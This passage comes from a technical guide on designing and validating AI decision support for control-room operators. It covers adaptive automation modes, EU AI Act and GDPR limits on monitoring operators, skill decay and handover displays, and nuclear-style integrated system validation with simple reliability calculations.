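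The change can also surprise the operator, who has to work out what the software has taken over when there is least time to do so. CODA makes three types of estimate, each for now and for the near future, and each at one of three levels. This gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, far too many to learn, so its designers condensed them into a short decision tree with only three modes. In the first, the software monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends and waits for approval. In the third, it takes over a routine task unless the controller objects. The display shows who has each task and gives a short reason for any change, such as high predicted traffic.

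Veyrié and colleagues developed these features in three workshops with expert controllers, students and researchers. An early version gave controllers five seconds to object, which they considered much too short. They suggested 10 or, preferably, 15 seconds, and wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the software started it. They also wanted to see mode changes five to six minutes ahead.

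These times come from the last workshop, which had only two controllers, so a team should test them. A five-minute preview is also impossible when a fault is sudden. For such faults, the AI's help could change in a fixed way that operators practise during training, so that they know what will happen without reading a message.

A display that rearranges itself also surprises experienced operators, who know where to look for a reading and lose time if the software has moved or hidden it.

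*When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis based on interviews with eight operators and a review of research, recommends limited, predictable changes that keep the layout stable and leave operators in control. Six designers tried out the resulting principles in a workshop, but operators have not yet tested a working display. Software that follows these principles could dim less relevant readings in place and show extra help in a reserved area. The aircraft that Aricò and colleagues hid could stay visible in grey instead.

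Help can also disappear when the operator needs it most. If CODA's estimate of the controller's mental state becomes too uncertain, the software leaves its most active mode so that it does not take over tasks on poor evidence. But busy controllers talk and move more, which disturbs brain signals, so the estimate could fail when workload is highest. A safer rule would stop the software from taking new tasks but let it finish those it has started. The software would then hand back the rest one at a time, once the controller confirms being ready for them.

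A simulator trial can test for all of these problems by varying the operator's load around the threshold, disconnecting a sensor during an upset and ending the help halfway through a task. The team should compare the adaptive version with one that gives constant help and one with a "help" button. If the adaptive version does no better than the button, it is not worth the added complexity.

### What European law allows

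Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to employers who use such systems and companies that sell them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. They give the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore does not cover software that only detects whether an operator is falling asleep.

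Stress is a harder case because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Under the guidelines, general monitoring of stress at work does not count as a medical or safety use, and systems for detecting burnout or depression at work are prohibited. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

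An employer could argue that detecting acute stress in a reactor operator protects lives, but it would have to show that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose and that a less intrusive method would not work. That would be difficult because, as described earlier, bodily signals rarely distinguish stress from effort. The Act does not list cognitive load among its example emotions, but a stress detector would still infer stress if it were called a "workload monitor".

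A system like CODA, which estimates workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, needs a legal assessment of each estimate. Leaving out stress would remove the most legally doubtful estimate, and would lose little useful information if the stress predictions are inaccurate.

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which can include a person's face, voice or way of typing. The ban therefore does not cover an estimate of load based only on open alarms and plant readings. Even so, the Act lists AI as high-risk if it monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later than the ban and include human oversight and informing workers and their representatives before use.

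The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. Heart recordings and estimates of fatigue can be health data, which employers may process only on special legal grounds. Consent is rarely a sound basis at work, because employees may be afraid to refuse. The employer must also define the purpose of the monitoring and collect only the data that purpose requires. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights, the employer must assess its effects first. Ordinary control-room logs are personal data too if someone can link them to the operator on duty.

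### Objections from operators and unions

Operators have reason to fear that data collected to help them will later be used against them, for instance in a performance review. A system that uses each bodily reading at the console and then deletes it protects them better than a promise from the current manager. The log can still record that the help changed and which threshold triggered the change. If the trigger was an estimate of fatigue, however, even that entry reveals something about the operator, so access to the log should also be limited.

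The estimate may also be wrong more often for some people than for others. Pereira and colleagues describe a study of 43 factory workers in which models of physical fatigue became significantly less accurate when applied to a different demographic group. Calibrating the software for each person, as Aricò and colleagues did, could reduce this problem. But an operator whose condition has changed since calibration, because of illness or medicine, could still get the wrong help. Operators therefore need a way to correct the estimate or switch it off without giving a reason.

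The controllers who advised CODA did not want a continuous display of their mental state because it could distract them. They preferred a simple fatigue warning with details on request, and suggested alerting the supervisor if a controller was overloaded or tired. Abbas and colleagues also consider sending the support to supervisors, but warn that revealing an operator's state raises ethical questions. A compromise is to tell the supervisor that a console needs a second person, without giving the reason.

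Unions want a say in whether such systems are introduced. The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, with a stronger role for collective bargaining. In Germany, works councils already have a right of co-determination over technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Employers have a good argument for measuring fatigue, since a missed sign of it could kill people, including the operators themselves, but this does not show that software should take over tasks when operators are tired. If the measurements show that operators are regularly exhausted by the fourth night, the employer can change the roster and may then no longer need to monitor individuals.

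## Keeping operators able to take over when the AI fails

Any AI support system eventually fails. A server may crash, a sensor may send it wrong data, or the plant may enter a state that the model's training didn't cover. An operator then has to do the work by hand, often without warning. How well they manage depends partly on what they were doing in the minutes and months before the failure.

### Bainbridge's argument

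In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest. This removes the easy tasks, which gave operators the practice they needed for the hard ones.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings around the target. After years of only watching the automation, an experienced operator may become inexperienced again. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lower load than usual.

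Companies install software because it decides faster or better than people, then ask an operator to monitor its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, not whether the computer is following its rules correctly.

The paper is an argument rather than an experiment. It combines three mechanisms that together put an operator out of the loop, but a design team needs to treat them separately.

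| What deteriorates | How fast | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the process | Within minutes to an hour, depending on the task | Regular active work |
| The operator's picture of the process | As soon as the operator stops following it; rebuilding it can take 15–30 minutes | A display for the handover |
| Skill | Probably over months | Practice without the AI |

### Attention during passive monitoring

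Bainbridge cited Mackworth's clock experiments, described earlier, to argue for using automatic alarms rather than people to monitor for rare faults. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they mean.

According to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), the decline in performance with time on a task is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. Evidence from real work is scarcer and less consistent. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of this decline in real work. One reported that radar operators detected less after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found no decline among 16 radar operators.

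Their own study covered 360 specialists reading the mammograms of more than a million women. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases, the share of cancers they detected did not fall, and the share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

These specialists had to make a decision about once a minute, whereas a control-room operator may go for hours without making one. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) varied the time between decisions in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. The group was small and the waits were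 far shorter than those on a quiet night shift, but the result suggests that long gaps between actions slow people's responses even in a short session.

Briefly returning an automated task to operators may help them notice later automation failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people do a flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. Participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people whose engine task stayed automated throughout.

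Software that detects fading attention cannot yet replace such measures. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found that traffic, time at the console, time of day and passivity caused by automation all affect vigilance. None of the studies validated a predictive model on live operations.

### A picture that goes out of date

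An alert operator can still be unprepared to take over. Someone controlling a process by hand keeps in mind the current readings, what they have just done, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

An operator supervising AI may sit at the console for hours without building up this knowledge, because nothing requires a decision. In the time budget described earlier, the operator had seven minutes to respond to a cooling fault, which is too short for a 15-minute review, so the operator has to act on a few facts. The 15-to-30-minute figure is an observation about older plants, not an experimental result. A team can replace it with its own figure by timing how long operators on a simulator take to describe the plant correctly after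 a sudden handover.

### Skills that fade without use

Operators' skills decay without practice, some faster than others. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that the loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that control room operators need to practise diagnosis and planning, the tasks AI support is most likely to take over, at least as much as operating the controls.

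Recent evidence on professionals who use AI comes from other fields, including medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

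Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences in age and sex between the two groups of patients and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once doctors had been exposed to AI. But the study was observational, so some other change at the centres may explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient stayed almost the same.

The doctors probably had not lost a skill through lack of practice either, since they still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the data without AI in the later period. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software marking growths for them. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk also suspected over-reliance on AI. If so, operators in a control room that switches its AI on and off could change their habits within weeks, well before they forget how to do the work.

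In software development, skill loss from supervising AI has been argued more than measured. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contend that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and developers' own accounts of losing interest in what they were supposed to check. This is evidence of poor checking, but it does not measure how much skill people lose over time.

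Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who start with AI may never acquire the underlying skills. In a control room, this problem could go unnoticed for years because today's experienced operators learned the job before the AI arrived. New operators therefore need to learn to diagnose faults without the AI before they use it.

### When conflict advice fails for the first time

In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested software that gave air traffic controllers AI-style advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft, and measured both the benefit of the advice and the effect of losing it. The advice improved conflict resolution performance by 13.7% and cut workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand.

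When the advice then failed for the first time, performance dropped, but controllers with a vertical situation display coped better. Ordinary radar shows traffic from above, with altitudes as numbers, so controllers have to imagine which aircraft are climbing or descending towards each other. A vertical display shows the traffic from the side. It reduced workload and improved situational awareness, and the better awareness offset the drop in performance by 30%.

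The display reduced the harm from the failure but did not eliminate it. It probably helped because it gave controllers a view of the traffic that did not depend on the advice. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) had earlier found that the two tools helped both novice and professional controllers, even when the advice was imperfect. A control room could similarly keep a simple diagram of flows, levels or line loadings in view, fed directly by the instruments.

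The first AI failure an operator experiences in a trial is the one most like a real failure, because the operator has seen only correct advice until then and has little reason to check it. After that, the operator is on guard. An operator who misses the first wrong recommendation and catches the next nine has a detection rate of 90%, despite missing the only error that came as a surprise.

The team should therefore give each operator a long run of correct advice before the first error, and report the result of that error separately. Because each operator has only one first failure, this takes many operators. If 12 operators all catch it, the true chance of missing it could still be as high as 22%, since

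(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

so a perfect result would occur about one time in 20 even at that rate. With 30 operators, the corresponding figure is just under 10%.

### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. With AI support, operators could diagnose a minor fault or choose tomorrow's grid layout before opening the AI's answer. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports starting with ten-minute periods, but it measured how well people noticed failures, not whether they kept their skills. The team should schedule the manual work for quiet periods and have a rule for ending it if a real fault occurs.

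US nuclear regulation provides one benchmark for keeping operators in practice. To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. These rules ensure that people do the job regularly, but an operator could meet the shift requirement while leaving most of the thinking to the AI.

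No established standard says how often operators should practise for an AI failure. One session per quarter would match the interval in the licence rule and is a reasonable first choice. Operators should do the first run of each session before any briefing or warm-up, so that it shows how much skill they have kept since the previous session. If their results have dropped, the interval is too long.

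The sessions should cover several kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the operator sees | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops | A warning and no new advice | Taking over a task halfway through |
| The AI freezes | Old advice that still looks current | Checking times and live readings |
| The AI is wrong | A plausible recommendation | Testing it against an independent reading |
| The AI gets worse gradually | More corrections than usual | Noticing the trend and reporting it |

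Planting such failures in the live system would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warned, artificially raising a computer's failure rate teaches operators to distrust it. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should include general strategies, such as stabilising the process before looking for the cause. A simple simulator is enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

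AI may make these sessions less work to prepare. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions plan to offer software that builds a training scenario from an instructor's description in ordinary language and summarises how trainees performed. This is a company announcement without results. Instructors would still have to add failures that an AI might leave out, including failures of the AI itself.

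### A rule for when to stop trusting the AI

In an upset, operators should not have to work out from scratch how many errors are too many. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI gives wrong advice 5% of the time when it is healthy and 50% of the time when something has broken inside it. Before any errors, there is a 1% chance that it is broken. After one wrong recommendation, the probability is

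(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

A second error in a row raises it to about 50%, and a third to 91%. A team could therefore tell operators to check every recommendation after one error and stop using the AI after two.

The calculation assumes that a healthy AI's errors are independent. One faulty sensor can cause several errors in a row, but that is an equally good reason to switch the AI off. Some signs should be enough on their own, such as advice based on a reading the operator knows is false, or data that has stopped updating. The rule also has to name who may switch the AI back on and what they must check first. Otherwise, a busy crew may restart it just because the warning has disappeared.

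### What the handover display should show

Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a coolant filter slowly clogs, the software opens the valve wider and the reactor temperature stays flat. The operator sees a normal temperature until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise. Bainbridge described this problem and recommended that automatic systems also monitor the variables they control for unusual changes. She also thought these systems should fail obviously rather than get worse gradually.

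A handover display should therefore show the result and how much the automation has been doing to produce it. For the valve, this means its current position, its position an hour ago and how much further it can open. The display should also briefly list what the AI has tried and whether it worked, so that the operator doesn't repeat a failed remedy. Actions still in progress should be at the top, because a pump due to start in 30 seconds could surprise someone who has just taken control.

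An AI that has crashed cannot report what it was doing, so separate software has to record the AI's activity continuously and display that record if the AI stops.

### One handover, step by step

In this invented example, an AI in a chemical plant has been adjusting a reactor's coolant valve. A filter is clogging, but neither the AI nor the operator has detected it. At 14:00, two temperature sensors give conflicting readings and the AI stops controlling the valve.

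| Time | What happens | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An alarm sounds, and the valve stays where it is | The AI has stopped, and nothing else is adjusting the cooling |
| 14:01 | The operator accepts control and asks a colleague to answer the telephone | The reactor will reach its shutdown limit at about 14:15 |
| 14:02 | The operator reads the handover display | The valve has opened from 40% to 85% in an hour; the AI started the spare pump at 13:50, but the flow did not recover |
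| 14:04 | The operator cuts the feed to the reactor by a fifth | Less feed means less heat, whichever sensor is right; the effect takes three minutes |
| 14:07 | The operator checks the effect | Both sensors should have stopped rising, even though they still disagree |
| 14:08 | The operator looks for the cause | Both pumps use the same filter, so a blockage there would explain why the spare did not help |
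| 14:11 | A field worker switches to a clean filter | The flow will jump, so the valve has to close gradually to avoid overcooling |
| 14:25 | The process is stable under manual control | The temperature has been steady for ten minutes, the valve has room to move, and the operator can predict what comes next |

The operator cuts the feed before finding the cause because this gains time and is safe whichever sensor reading is correct. The search is then shorter because the operator knows that the AI has already tried the spare pump. If the display had shown only the temperature, the operator might have started that pump again and wasted several minutes waiting.

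The example also needs to cover the case where nobody accepts control at 14:01. A simple automatic rule could cut the feed after two minutes without a reply. The AI stays off until a technician has repaired the faulty sensor, because otherwise it would withdraw again for the same reason.

### Staffing for the hours without AI

If a company cuts staff because AI has lowered the workload, the remaining operators may be overloaded when the AI fails. In the experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues, the advice cut workload by 46.4%, so losing it would raise workload by about 87% (1/0.536 ≈ 1.87). If the same ratio applied to working time, an operator who was busy 50% of the time with the AI would be busy 93% of the time without it. Workload scores do not convert directly to working time, so the team should repeat its timeline analysis with the AI switched off.

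If several consoles use the same model, they can all lose it at once, and colleagues will then have no time to help one another. The team has to know how many extra people it needs, how soon they can arrive and how the crew will cope until then. If help takes 40 minutes to arrive, the crew needs a way to reduce the work within the first few minutes. Air traffic managers can restrict the number of flights entering a sector, and a chemical plant can lower its output. If the crew has no way to reduce the work, the extra people need to be on site.

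### Whether human backup is worth its cost

Paying operators to stand by can make financial sense even as AI improves and a failure may never come. Suppose that staffing one console around the clock takes five people and costs $750,000 a year. An AI failure would cause $50 million of damage, and an operator would prevent that damage half the time. Operators would then save an average of $25 million per failure, so the staffing pays for itself if the AI fails more often than about once in 33 years.

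If lack of practice cuts operators' success rate to 10%, the saving falls to $5 million and the AI would have to fail about once every seven years to justify their cost. Operators who are out of practice are therefore a poor investment, and cutting training first is the wrong way to save money.

Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an article based on a chapter of *Safety by Design*, gives the usual reply that operators step in less often as automation improves, but the decisions left to them are harder, more urgent and more consequential. Operators are there to handle rare failures, and for that they need the authority, awareness and time to act. An emergency button alone provides none of these. Bainbridge had likewise suggested that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators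 the least practice.

This reply justifies training operators well, but not keeping them as backup where they could never succeed. Bainbridge herself called for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and thought a company should not build the process if it could neither provide one nor accept the consequences. She also favoured automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Human backup makes most sense when a process is expensive or dangerous to stop and operators have several minutes to think, as when a power grid loses its lines one by one.

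The claim that an AI almost never fails is also hard to establish. An AI that fails about once every three years still has about a 5% chance of running for ten years without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 33 years, a company would need about 100 years of operation without a failure. Several sites could pool their records to reach that total, provided they ran the same version under similar conditions. After a major update, much of that record would no longer apply.

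## Testing the whole control room with operators

Integrated system validation tests the finished control room, including its software, procedures and staffing, by putting real crews through realistic simulated events. It is needed because a control room can pass every trial described so far and still fail as a whole. A crew that can handle an alarm flood, judge a recommendation and take over from the AI in separate trials may be unable to do all three in the same hour with one person on a break.

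NUREG-0711, the guide NRC staff use to review human factors in nuclear plants, describes the test procedure in detail. The current revision dates from 2012, before today's AI support, but the method also suits other kinds of control room.

### Setting the test in advance

The design team first compares the displays and controls, on paper, with the task analysis, looking for missing items and for items that no task needs, since these add clutter. It also checks the design on paper against human factors guidelines. Once the team has corrected the significant problems, the design goes to a validation team whose members had no part in designing it.

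The validation team chooses the scenarios, which the NRC expects to include normal operation, accidents, and failures of sensors, alarms, displays and computerised procedures. Some scenarios should raise the workload sharply after a quiet period, and some should make a mistake likely so that the team can see whether the crew recovers. The team should not favour textbook accidents, events that are easy to simulate or events it expects every crew to handle.

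One of the harder examples in the guide is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors have also failed. The crew lacks the clearest sign of a leak and has to infer one from slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes.

The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and their mix of age and experience should match that of the plant's staff. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance. The usability test of GridOptions would not qualify, because two of its three operators were chosen for their excellent earlier results. Some runs should also use the smallest crew the plant allows.

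The team labels each measure as pass/fail if the team uses it to judge whether the design is acceptable, or diagnostic if it helps explain the result. For a cooling fault, starting the spare pump in time could be the pass/fail measure, with cognitive load and situational awareness as diagnostic ones.

Each measure also needs a criterion based on an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing control room, the record of several earlier control rooms, or expert judgment. Cognitive load and situational awareness have no agreed limits, so the existing control room is usually the best comparison for them.

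### Four versions of the same fault

Validating AI support takes more than a scenario in which the AI crashes, because operators also have to cope with advice that looks normal but is wrong or late. The team can build four versions from one fault. In the earlier time budget for a chemical plant, the operator had to act on a cooling fault by minute 9. Suppose that a low-flow alarm now sounds at minute 2, whatever the AI does:

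| AI advice | What happens | The crew passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At minute 2, the AI recommends starting the spare pump | The spare pump is running by minute 9 |
| Wrong | The AI gives the same advice, but the real cause is a closed valve | The crew opens the valve or stops the reaction by minute 9 |
| Late | The correct advice arrives at minute 7 | The spare pump is running by minute 9, and the late advice does not make the crew undo a correct step |
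| Missing | The AI keeps running but gives no advice | The crew finds the cause from the instruments and starts the spare pump by minute 9 |

The team needs all four versions because a crew that completely distrusts the AI could pass the last three and still lose time when its advice is correct. In a further run, the AI should visibly stop, which is easier to notice than an AI that runs normally but misses the fault.

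As in the earlier trials of AI failure, the AI should give correct advice in most runs, and the team should report each crew's first encounter with wrong or missing advice separately. The order of the scenarios should differ between crews. The NRC advises planning this order rather than randomizing it, because random assignment evens out differences only with many crews.

### Running the test

The simulator has to include the displays that a scenario does not require, because they affect how quickly operators find the ones they need. It should also reproduce the room's noise and lighting, and the delay before a reading reaches the screen. If the control room uses AI support, the team should test the exact version of the model that will go into service and feed it data with realistic gaps and errors. An AI tested only on clean simulator data may look more reliable than it will be in the plant.

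Crews get the same training as ordinary operators and continue until their results stop improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios. A pilot test with other participants helps the team find faults in the test itself.

The people running the test can also influence it. An instructor who pauses before answering a crew's question over the telephone may reveal that it was the right question to ask. The NRC therefore expects briefings to be standard and people playing field workers or grid dispatchers to give scripted answers.

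### Explaining and correcting every failure

Suppose one crew out of eight follows the wrong advice and starts the spare pump against a closed valve. The recording might show that the operator tried to check the motor current, but a procedure window was covering the reading. "Operator error" would describe this failure but not explain it. The validation team should look for other readings that the window can cover, since the failure may be part of a wider problem.

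The NRC requires the team to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before accepting the design. It also expects the team to consider small problems together, because several minor faults on one display can add up to a serious one. After a correction, the team normally repeats the kind of test that revealed the problem and checks that the correction has not caused a new one. In this example, the team needs to repeat the test with crews who have not seen the closed valve before.

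Narrow successes need an explanation too. A crew passes the test if it acts ten seconds before the time limit, but a slightly slower crew would not. The NRC asks for a margin because performance in the plant may vary more than it did in the test.

### What ten successful trials can prove

Suppose that ten crews each face wrong advice once and none of them fails. By the calculation used earlier for an operator's first AI failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is

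1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in four. The bound falls slowly as the number of trials rises:

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in ten trials would raise the bound to 39%. If the team then changed the design, the earlier successes would count for less because they came from the old one.

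The trials also have to be independent. Two crews doing five runs each provide less information than ten crews doing one run each, because a crew that handles its first run well will probably handle the others well too.

Response times give the team more information than a count of passes. Suppose crews have seven minutes to respond, and two designs each pass all ten trials, with median response times of 4 and 5.5 minutes. With a spread (σ) of 0.3, the formula from the time budget predicts that 3% of responses will be late with the first design and 21% with the second. The second design would still pass all ten trials about 9% of the time. These estimates are rough because they assume a particular spread, but they give the team a reason to prefer the first design.

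The accident rate also depends on how often the AI gives wrong advice, which a trial's failure rate does not measure. If the AI gave this kind of wrong advice once in ten years and operators failed to correct it 26% of the time, one error would go uncorrected about every 39 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the error could cause and on what else would prevent that harm, such as an automatic shutdown.

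If none of a company's ten crews fails when the AI gives wrong advice about a closed valve, the company can report that result, but ten trials are too few to show that operators catch 99% of the AI's errors. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 299 trials without a failure, and even those would cover only the kinds of error tested. For rare, serious failures, a company needs other protection as well as a successful validation.

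### Three licensed crews in Idaho

Licensed crews are scarce, and developers often need them long before validation. Idaho National Laboratory tested a prototype operator support system with three crews from a commercial nuclear plant. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies in a full-scale simulator. The system was meant to detect faults early, diagnose them, predict what the plant would do next and recommend a response. Argonne National Laboratory supplied the fault detection.

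In the first study, two crews of three used a panel to control the system that regulates the volume and chemistry of the reactor's coolant. The panel combined touchscreens and a large overview display with conventional instruments. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) reports that the crews' feedback revealed stylistic problems and points to consider in designing future control rooms.

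The second study added the turbine controls. In one simulated fault, the turbine pressure did not match the position of a steam valve and the flow through it. The developers had two designs for the warning, one with text alone and one with text and a trend graph. Ulrich and colleagues also raise the issue of cognitive tunnelling, a narrowing of attention like the one stress can cause. A fault warning could cause it by drawing the whole crew's attention to one part of the panel.

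These studies were a good use of scarce crews because they found problems while the design was still easy to change. They were not validation studies, which would have needed more than three crews. Even if none of the three had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 63%.

### When students can stand in for operators

Most of the experiments on AI support described so far used students, so their results may not all carry over to professionals. The NRC has studied this question with the University of Central Florida. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain that much of the evidence behind the NRC's human factors guidance comes from aviation and defence, partly because experiments with nuclear crews are expensive and hard to arrange.

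The researchers trained students to act as reactor operators on simplified panels. The students checked instruments, watched for changes and carried out control actions. Watching for changes was the hardest task and produced the highest workload, whichever kind of screen the students used.

In a follow-up, formerly licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played their supervisor, to keep the experience as close as possible to the students'. This also reduced a common difficulty in experiments with professionals, which is that they can reach a good outcome in many different ways. According to the NRC, the follow-up validated the findings from the students.

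Hughes and colleagues limit this use of students to skill-based and rule-based tasks, which people can do through practice or by following instructions. Students lack the plant knowledge for tasks that no procedure fully covers. Testing with students can therefore help a team learn whether people notice an alert, find a reading or complete a procedure step. It is a poor guide to whether a crew would reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis, since that may depend on knowing how the plant behaves.

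The scripted supervisor is also unsuitable for validation, which has to include the supervisor's own decisions. Scripting makes an experiment easier to control, but in a real crew the supervisor may be the person who questions the AI or fails to question it.

In later experiments in the same programme, reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that letting software act unless someone objected sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload. Participants' prior tendency to trust automation predicted how they used it and what they thought of it. A validation team should therefore include trusting and sceptical operators with a mix of experience.

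### A test framework for grids, railways and air traffic

Fields without a guide like NUREG-0711 may be able to use parts of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a project summary on the EU's research website, describes a test framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Each of the three fields has its own open simulator. Software disrupts the simulation with cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the indicators then measure how well the AI recovers.

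The framework also includes procedures for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience of using the AI. The summary covers work up to 30 September 2025 and reports progress with the AI, including a model that learned by imitation and outperformed others that learned by trial and error. It does not report results from operators.

An AI that recovers well from a cyberattack could still leave the operator confused about what it did, so the technical indicators cannot replace the human ones. A team also has to choose in advance which few of the 62 indicators will determine the result, because comparing two equally good systems on all 62 at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three significant differences by chance.

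### When the EU AI Act applies

An assessor in the European Union also has to check two articles of the AI Act. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use it. Neither applies to control rooms yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them without changing their content. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first.

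The new start date for the rules on most systems in critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. According to the law firm VdA, this date is for stand-alone high-risk systems, while rules for AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the stand-alone systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes critical infrastructure.

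A system already in service on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and remain outside these rules for years. The assessor should record the installation date and every later change.

The Act's infrastructure category covers software used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name railways, air traffic control or chemical plants, although other parts of the Act may cover AI used there. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software used only for convenience or better performance counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

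Draft guidelines summarised on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how hard it can be to apply this test to a control room. They class an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it warns the control centre of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft's test a "narrow gateway".

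The draft excludes the warning tool partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks the risk that the tool will miss a real problem while operators are depending on it, much as alarms stayed silent in the 2003 blackout. A company that considers its warning tool low-risk should therefore be able to show that operators would notice such a problem in time without it.

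### What the Act requires of operators

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text of the design duties, which require that the people overseeing the AI can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse its output and stop it safely. The supplier has to help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automation.

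The article sets no limit on workload and no minimum for time or situational awareness, so an operator could have all the powers it lists but only 20 seconds to use them. Knowing about over-reliance does not prevent it, so a training slide on the subject is weak evidence that operators will avoid it. A stop button can halt the AI without making the plant safe if nothing else is controlling the temperature. A validation that includes wrong advice from the AI and a sudden handover to the operator provides much better evidence on all three points.

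The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the organisation using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. The article does not explain how to test competence or how many people one console needs.

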